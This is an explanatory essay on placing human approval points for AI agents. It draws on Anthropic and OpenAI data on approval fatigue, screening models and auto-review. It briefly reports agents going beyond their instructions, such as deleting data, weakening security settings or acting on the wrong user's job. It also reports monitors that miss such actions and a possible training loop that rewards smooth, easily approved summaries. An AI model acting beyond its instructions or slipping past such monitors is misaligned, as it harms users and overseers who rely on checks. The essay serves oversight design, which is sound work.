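Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something risky. An observer monitors an agent that works by itself. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

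*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. It adopts this scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But a single task may need several levels. For example, the caseworker could be an observer while the agent searches the register and an approver when it writes to the landlord.

### Where the approval points can go

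| Arrangement | What the person sees | What they can judge | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | One command, edit or message at a time | Whether this step is acceptable | What the steps add up to |
| Approve a plan | The intended steps, before any of them happen | Whether the agent has interpreted the request correctly | Details the plan leaves out, and later departures from it |
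| Approve costly or irreversible actions | The few actions that a rule marks as serious | Whether this payment, deletion or letter is right | Harm from actions that the rule treats as minor |
| Let a second model screen actions | Only what the second model refers to them | Whether they meant to allow this | Harm that the second model lets through |
| Watch and interrupt | The work as it happens, or a log of it | Whether the work is going in the right direction | Anything that happens before they look |

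Requiring a person to approve every action gives them the most chances to stop the agent, but little help in deciding when to do so. A caseworker who reads "change household size from 3 to 2" can't tell whether the change is right without knowing why the agent proposed it.

A plan supplies that context, but the agent writes it before it has learned much. If the register lists two landlords with the same name, the plan won't show which one the agent will choose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

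Requiring an agent to ask before high-stakes or irreversible actions is similar to setting the threshold for deferring a case by how much harm an error would do. The grant office could let the agent edit a draft, which staff can restore, but require it to get permission before sending a letter or deleting a record. This rule can miss small actions that add up. Forty minor edits to a file, each reversible, could together change whether a household qualifies.

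Watching an agent work is suitable when people can reverse its actions. It is less suitable for actions like sending an email, which the agent can finish before anyone can stop it. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain websites, which only helps if the user keeps looking at the screen.

### How people respond to permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In early 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

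A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, just as rarely overriding a good model doesn't prove that staff are. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read them. It doesn't show that they catch dangers in plans, because a plan gives people more to object to, including matters of taste.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

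A screening model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both the model and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943. If the model had only flagged commands and left the decision to the testers, they would have stopped 137, unless the flags made them more careful.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so people may do better when a mistake would destroy their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so people may do worse in ordinary use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. Its evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose between manual approval and automatic screening themselves, and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those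 with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening.

An earlier Anthropic study looked at how people change with experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces its main findings: experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt more often. Among new users, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By about 750 sessions, Blockchain News reports, the share was above 40%, while interruptions had risen from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

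This may mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. It could also be a side effect of the change in mode, because users who approve everything in advance can stop a bad action only by interrupting, not by refusing permission. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group who may do harder work. The figures show that people move from approving to watching as they gain experience, but not whether they catch more mistakes that way.

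An agent can also stop to ask where no approval point has been set. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports a study in which Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. An organisation can't rely on an agent's questions alone, since an agent that has misread a request may not detect anything to clarify.

### One harmful action among 100 requests

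Suppose the grant office's agent produces 100 approval requests a day, and one is for a harmful email that would send one household's bank details to another. The office can show a caseworker all 100 requests, or have a screening model pick the five riskiest for the caseworker and let the other 95 go ahead.

Let *A* be the chance that the caseworker refuses the harmful request when it is one of 100, and *B* the chance when it is one of five. Let *s* be the chance that the screening model includes it in the five. Asking about everything catches the harmful action with probability *A*, and asking about five catches it with probability *s* × *B*. Five requests are better when

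*s* > *A*/*B*.

Results from Anthropic's testers give a rough value for *A*. If people catch 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, and the harmful request is equally likely to come at any point, *A* is 11%. For *s*, the table uses the 89% achieved by Anthropic's screening model, although blocking a command and ranking it in the top five are different tasks. The other figures for attention are assumptions.

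| The caseworker's attention | Harm caught when asked about all 100 | Harm caught when asked about 5, if *s* is 89% | Asking about 5 is better if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor in both cases (*A* = 11%, *B* = 17%) | 11% | 15% | 65% |
| Better with few requests (*A* = 11%, *B* = 70%) | 11% | 62% | 16% |
| Careful in both cases (*A* = 65%, *B* = 70%) | 65% | 62% | 93% |

The improvement in the middle row does not have to take more of the caseworker's time. Reviewing a hundred requests at six seconds each takes ten minutes, as does reviewing five at two minutes each. The share of harmful requests among those the caseworker sees also rises from 1% to 18%. But if the caseworker keeps clicking without reading, as in the top row, cutting the number of requests achieves little.

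If the caseworker stays careful, asking about all 100 gives slightly better results than the other options. But at two minutes per request, this takes three hours and 20 minutes a day, and the agent has to wait each time. An office might accept this for a short period or for a very dangerous task.

Asking about everything also works better when the screening model can't detect a particular kind of harm. If the agent has confused two applicants called J. Brown and the email therefore looks exactly like the routine ones, *s* could be close to zero. Even a tired caseworker who catches 11% is then better than one who never sees the request. As with automated decisions, adding a few randomly chosen requests to the five would show over time what the screening model misses.

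The office could instead have the software block all five actions without asking anyone. This would stop the harmful one 89% of the time, compared with 62% if the caseworker in the middle row decides, but it would also block about four harmless actions a day. Asking is worthwhile if blocking those four matters, or if the caseworker has information that the screening model doesn't.

Anthropic tested its screening model on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the model let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. The user could have answered "is this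 your job?" in a second. Asking for approval this way works better than asking whether a long command is safe, which many users can't judge.

### Where current products stop

Claude Code now sorts actions into three groups. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers keep earlier versions and can reverse them. Most other actions go to the screening model, which sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't persuade it. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code, the screening model wrongly blocked 0.4%.

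When an action is blocked, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to requesting approval for individual actions. This arrangement became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

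OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, draws the line at the edge of a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer in which the agent can work freely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happened to 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to a reviewing model, which approved them | 713 |
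| Rejected, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. Those figures measure convenience. To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used constructed cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings, and the reviewing model rejected 90.3% of them. They warn that the model gives no guarantee and isn't designed to catch an agent that hides its intentions. In OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, users can select manual approval from the start, but they have to turn on automatic review in the settings before they can select it.

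Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, need different approval points because they work in the background and deal with shops, email and other people. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users write and a separate check before a dot acts. A dot has to stop before it spends money. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026), the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. This is a good approval point because everything the user needs to check fits on one screen and most people know whether they want to buy something. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example of a dot that detects a drop in a television's price and starts a refund request once the user approves.

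An activity view announced on 2 December 2026 also lets Dots users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

For apps that people connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings. ChatGPT can always ask, ask only before making changes, ask only about riskier actions, or never ask. An action counts as riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it may offer to allow all future low-risk actions along with the current one. This reduces interruptions, but users may end up deciding when the agent should ask in future while they are in the middle of a task and want to get on with it.

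Mistral, a French AI company, requires approval at more points. According to its *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule is easy to explain to users and gives them control over each of these actions. But a task with dozens of such actions would require dozens of approvals, and Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands under those conditions.

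### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues see a problem beyond the number of requests. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

The user of an agent has to divide their attention between getting the work done and checking how the agent does it. To judge a request properly, they have to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the next step could cause. The agent produces reasoning, commands and drafts faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests.

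Someone who hands over a task practises it less, and a newcomer may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

They then describe a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what the agents do. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer treats approval as proof that someone checked the action.

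Some of these claims have stronger support than others. Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence that attention falls as requests accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss largely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence on skill loss in medicine is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and give no example of a product in which it has happened.

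They propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Some remedies make people think before they approve. The user might record their own view first, choose between several options instead of answering yes or no, or say what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies save people's attention for the decisions that need it. Software can check whatever requires no judgement, and the agent can finish a group of related changes and present them together. In the grant office, the caseworker would then see all the edits to one application at once, which would expose the forty small changes that looked harmless one at a time.

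An organisation can also monitor the oversight itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise. Planting errors gives more direct evidence, and the organisation could give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving and have no output targets.

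Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start focusing on whatever is measured. They have not tested the remedies together on agents. Forcing people to think first has also had mixed results, as the experiments with meals and heart sounds showed.

### The case for asking less often

Trębacz and colleagues think frequent requests are themselves dangerous. People who tire of them give the agent broad permissions in advance or turn the requests off, and those who keep answering may approve things they don't understand. On this view, people are more likely to consider each answer carefully if an agent asks three times a week than if it asks 700 times.

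Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they too want to reserve people's attention for decisions that require human judgement, but they don't think better software is enough. They argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and no screen can fix long shifts or a reviewer's lack of necessary knowledge. They also question the expectation that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something for the user to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan.

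Asking less often can also make each request harder to judge, which the example of 100 requests leaves out. A caseworker who sees only five requests has not followed the other 95 actions and may not know enough about the task. Each request therefore has to include what the user originally asked for, what the agent has done so far, what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. A record of the agent's actions is safer to include than the agent's own summary, which may leave out a failure.

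Neither side has shown what happens over months. Anthropic's experiment compared people with a screening model only within single sessions, so it did not test whether attention recovers when requests become rare, or whether someone who has relied on screening for six months can still recognise a dangerous action. The grant office could find out by planting harmful requests that trigger no real action, as Anthropic did. If 20 caseworkers each received one a week, the office would have 260 results after three months and another 260 after six. A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55% would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a fall to 65% would not. The office could start with more approval points than it expects to need, and remove a type of request only while the catch rate on the remaining ones does not fall.
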